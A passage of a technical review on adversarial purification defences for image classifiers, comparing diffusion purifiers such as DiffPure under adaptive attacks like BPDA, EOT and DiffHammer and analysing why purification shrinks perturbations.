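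Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, observe that networks often misclassify attacked images with high confidence, and that stronger attacks make the wrong answer more confident. A defence that simply raised confidence would therefore make matters worse. Their method first changes the input to make the classifier less certain, then changes it again to make the classifier more certain, combining both stages with an auxiliary task such as reconstructing the image. In the two-mode example, this would mean moving the input back to the ridge between the modes before choosing a side, though confidence alone does not determine which side is right.

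In *ZeroPur*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) blur a copy of the attacked image, then adjust the attacked image itself so that the classifier's internal representation of it moves towards that of the blurred copy. After several rounds, they push the image further in the same direction. They found that blurring usually shifts an attacked image roughly back towards the natural one. The method needs no generative model or extra training.

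### Why the early figures fell

An adaptive attack has to calculate gradients through the purifier as well as the classifier. BPDA, a method by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, runs the purifier normally but calculates gradients as if it were a simpler function, usually one that returns its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this approximation works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image little, but poorly against diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. A high score under BPDA is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is secure.

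Randomness also makes DiffPure harder to attack, because it uses new noise every time, so a perturbation that defeats it once may fail the next time. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many random runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). This takes a lot of computation, since each gradient has to pass through dozens of denoising steps. Yeh and colleagues cite Croce and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that evaluations of defences like these had often used attacks that were too weak or applied incorrectly.

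Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that projected gradient descent with EOT defeats diffusion purifiers more often than AutoAttack does. To save memory, they calculated the gradients through a shortened denoising process. DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84% with an attack step size of 0.005 and 62.93% with 0.025, so a badly chosen step size alone could have made the defence look 16 points better. *ADBM* (2024) used the full gradients, with 200 attack steps and 20 random runs for each step, and found that adding more steps or runs did not make the attack stronger.

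Collaert and colleagues used DiffHammer, a newer attack that searches for the random denoising paths on which the purifier is weakest. They also submitted each adversarial image ten times and counted the images that the system classified correctly all ten times.

| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 ($\ell_\infty$ attacks) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, in the original study | 70.64% |
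| Projected gradient descent with EOT, shortened gradients | 46.84% |
| Projected gradient descent with EOT, full gradients | 45.83% |
| DiffHammer, average over ten tries | 40.64% |
| DiffHammer, right on all ten tries | 17.70% |

The last row matters if an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Randomness also makes predictions less consistent when there is no attack. DiffPure's average accuracy on clean images was 89.99%, but it classified only 73.69% of them correctly on all ten tries.

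Larger images show the same pattern. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested a diffusion purifier on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 80.31% on clean images, 46.92% under an attack with 20 steps and ten random runs per step, and 35.31% under one with 200 steps and 20 runs per step. The stronger attack took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images, which helps explain why many studies used weaker ones. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) shows how to compute exact gradients for such purifiers with less memory.

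Transformations that take less compute are also less effective against an attacker who knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that look at web-shop pages, where a seller might have perturbed the images. JPEG compression gave 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did. Adding Gaussian noise gave 39.6% and 12.1%, respectively.

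### The best purifiers and adversarial training

Liu and colleagues improved diffusion purifiers by training them on attacks. They searched for perturbations that made a classifier misclassify the denoised image, reshaped them to resemble Gaussian noise, and trained the diffusion model to remove them together with ordinary noise. On CIFAR-10, this raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% against the stronger attack, which used 200 steps, 20 random runs and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy on unperturbed images was about 90%.

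They got their best result, 86.43% accuracy on clean images and 69.63% under attack, with a newer diffusion model and a larger classifier. But they tested it with only 20 attack steps and ten random runs, and the stronger attack lowered the accuracy of their other improved purifiers by five to seven points. The leading adversarially trained model in Bunzel's comparison was more accurate on both clean and attacked images, scoring 75.28% under attack. Collaert and colleagues likewise conclude that adversarial training protects better against attackers who have full access to gradients.

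Purification can still protect a classifier that is already in use, and it works well against attackers who do not know about it. Yeh and colleagues also try to make attacks require more computation. Their system runs two connected diffusion processes, and attacking one image took about 22,700 seconds, compared with 3,600 for DiffPure. It scored 53.12% under projected gradient descent with EOT, compared with 46.88% for DiffPure. These percentages fit a sample of 32 or 64 images, which would make the difference two or four images. The system also scored 93.75% against an attack designed for a single diffusion process, but Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their approximate gradients may overstate its robustness.

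*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that Lee and Kim's purifier, tested on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, reaches 70.74% accuracy on clean images and 42.15% on images attacked with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

### What purification does to a perturbation

Liu and Wei found that DiffPure moves attacked CIFAR-10 images further from their clean originals, which contradicts the obvious explanation that it succeeds by restoring them. The average $\ell_2$ distance from the originals was 1.08 after an attack of size 8/255 and 3.64 after purification. A standard measure of visual similarity to the originals also fell, from 0.965 to 0.796. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly finds that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often smooth or redirect it.

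Most of an image's movement during purification comes from the purifier's own randomness. When Liu and Wei fixed the random numbers, slightly different versions of one image all moved in nearly the same direction and ended up much closer together, with the radius of the group shrinking from 1.00 to 0.24. When they used new random numbers each time, the radius grew to 3.28.

Fixing the random numbers also separates the protection due to shrinking from that due to unpredictability. When the attacker knew the numbers in advance, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. These results suggest that most of the measured robustness came from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise. They don't estimate security in practice, because few real attackers would know the numbers.

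EOT does not remove this uncertainty, because it finds the best attack on the purifier's average behaviour, while the image is purified in a single random run. The averaged attack had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the best attack on that run. If causing an error requires moving the image 0.5 along the best direction, an averaged attack of length 1 moves it only 0.17 in that direction, about a third of the distance needed.

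Purification shrinks perturbations, which accounts well for the remaining robustness. Liu and Wei measured how much of a small random perturbation was left after purification. They used this and the smallest perturbations that fooled the undefended classifier to predict accuracy under attack, without attacking the purifier.

| Purifier, with fixed random numbers | Share of perturbation left | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
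|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise, random denoising | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| No added noise, random denoising | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Added noise, deterministic denoising | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

When purification leaves 23% of a perturbation, a change of 8/255 affects the classifier roughly as much as a change of 1.8/255 would without purification. Most of the shrinking happens during denoising and in directions where natural images hardly vary, such as the coordinate $u$, while perturbations in directions where they vary more mostly survive.

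### Using the shape of the data during training

Developers can also use what they know about the data distribution while training the classifier. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) did this with perturbations that stay on the data manifold, the thin region that natural images occupy. A generative model $g$ turns a short code $z$ into an image, and the attacker changes the code instead of the pixels:

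$$\max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta}L\big(\theta,\,g(z+\zeta),\,y\big).$$

The result might be the same digit with a different slant or thicker strokes. Training on such images improved accuracy on clean test images. But Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, so this training misses the directions those attacks use. In the two-coordinate example, a perturbation that stays on the manifold changes only $x$, so training on it does not train the classifier to stop using $u$.

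Adding noise shaped by the data's principal directions, the directions in which the data vary most, has a similar drawback. For a linear model with squared loss, adding noise $n$ with covariance matrix $C$ to an input $z$ gives an average loss of

$$\mathbb E\big[(w\cdot(z+n)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot z-y)^2+w^{\top}C\,w.$$

The noise therefore acts as a penalty on large weights. In the example, the variance of $x$ across both classes is 5 and the variance of $u$ is 0.01. Noise with a tenth of these variances gives a penalty of $0.5\,w_x^2+0.001\,w_u^2$, which does little to reduce the model's use of $u$. Spreading the same total noise evenly over the two coordinates makes the penalty on $w_u$ about 250 times larger. For robustness, the noise needs to cover the directions in which the data do not vary.

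Generative models can also supply extra training images. Liu and colleagues note that recent adversarial training uses images from diffusion models to prevent overfitting. With more images from the same modes, memorising hard examples helps the network less. This approach uses the generative model only during training, so there is no purifier for an attacker to exploit at test time.

### Whether success supports the training-example account

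These studies do not show that purifiers work by returning an input to the training examples that supported it. Purifiers do learn from training images, and PixelDefend's generative model learned from the same ones as the classifier. But none of the studies measured the training examples' contributions or influence before and after purification, and several of their results have simpler explanations.

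A purifier that matches the training data more closely does not necessarily protect a classifier better. Liu and Wei compared the distributions of purified and clean images, using a standard distance between sets of images, and found no consistent relation between that distance and robustness. Liu and colleagues found that training a diffusion model on attacks made it protect the classifier better, even though its generated images matched real ones less closely, with the same kind of distance rising from 3.2 to 5.2. Training on attacks raised accuracy under attack to 51.46%, while more training on clean images left it at 47.27%. The improvement came from information about the classifier's weaknesses rather than from a closer match to the data.

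Randomness can protect a classifier without using training examples. *Purify++* (2023) found that adjusting the strength of the randomness improved purification significantly. In the tests on web-shop pages, the overall amount of noise determined robustness, and estimating from each input where to add noise, or how much, did not improve it further.

The shrinking is better evidence for the account because it depends on the shape of the data. Reducing the contrast of every picture would also shrink differences, but it would weaken the picture as much as the perturbation. A useful purifier has to remove variation that natural images lack and keep the variation that distinguishes their classes. It can learn to do this only from data or from built-in assumptions, such as those behind blurring. The results therefore support one part of the account, that many attacks use directions in which the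 training data hardly vary. They don't show that the attack changed the contributions of particular examples, or that purification restored them.

A researcher could test this by keeping the classifier fixed and training two diffusion purifiers, one on all the classifier's training images and the other on the same images with one mode removed, such as pandas in snow. If purifiers work by moving inputs towards the right mode, the second should protect pictures of pandas in snow much less well, and the classifier should tend to mistake them for the classes of neighbouring modes. If purifiers work by shrinking perturbations in general, both should protect those pictures about equally well whenever they shrink perturbations by the same amount. The researcher would need to fix the random numbers during the attack, since the attacker's uncertainty about them could otherwise hide the difference.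 The researcher could then measure influence on the clean, attacked and purified versions of each picture, using the correct label in the formula each time, to see whether the training examples that supported the clean picture also support the purified one.
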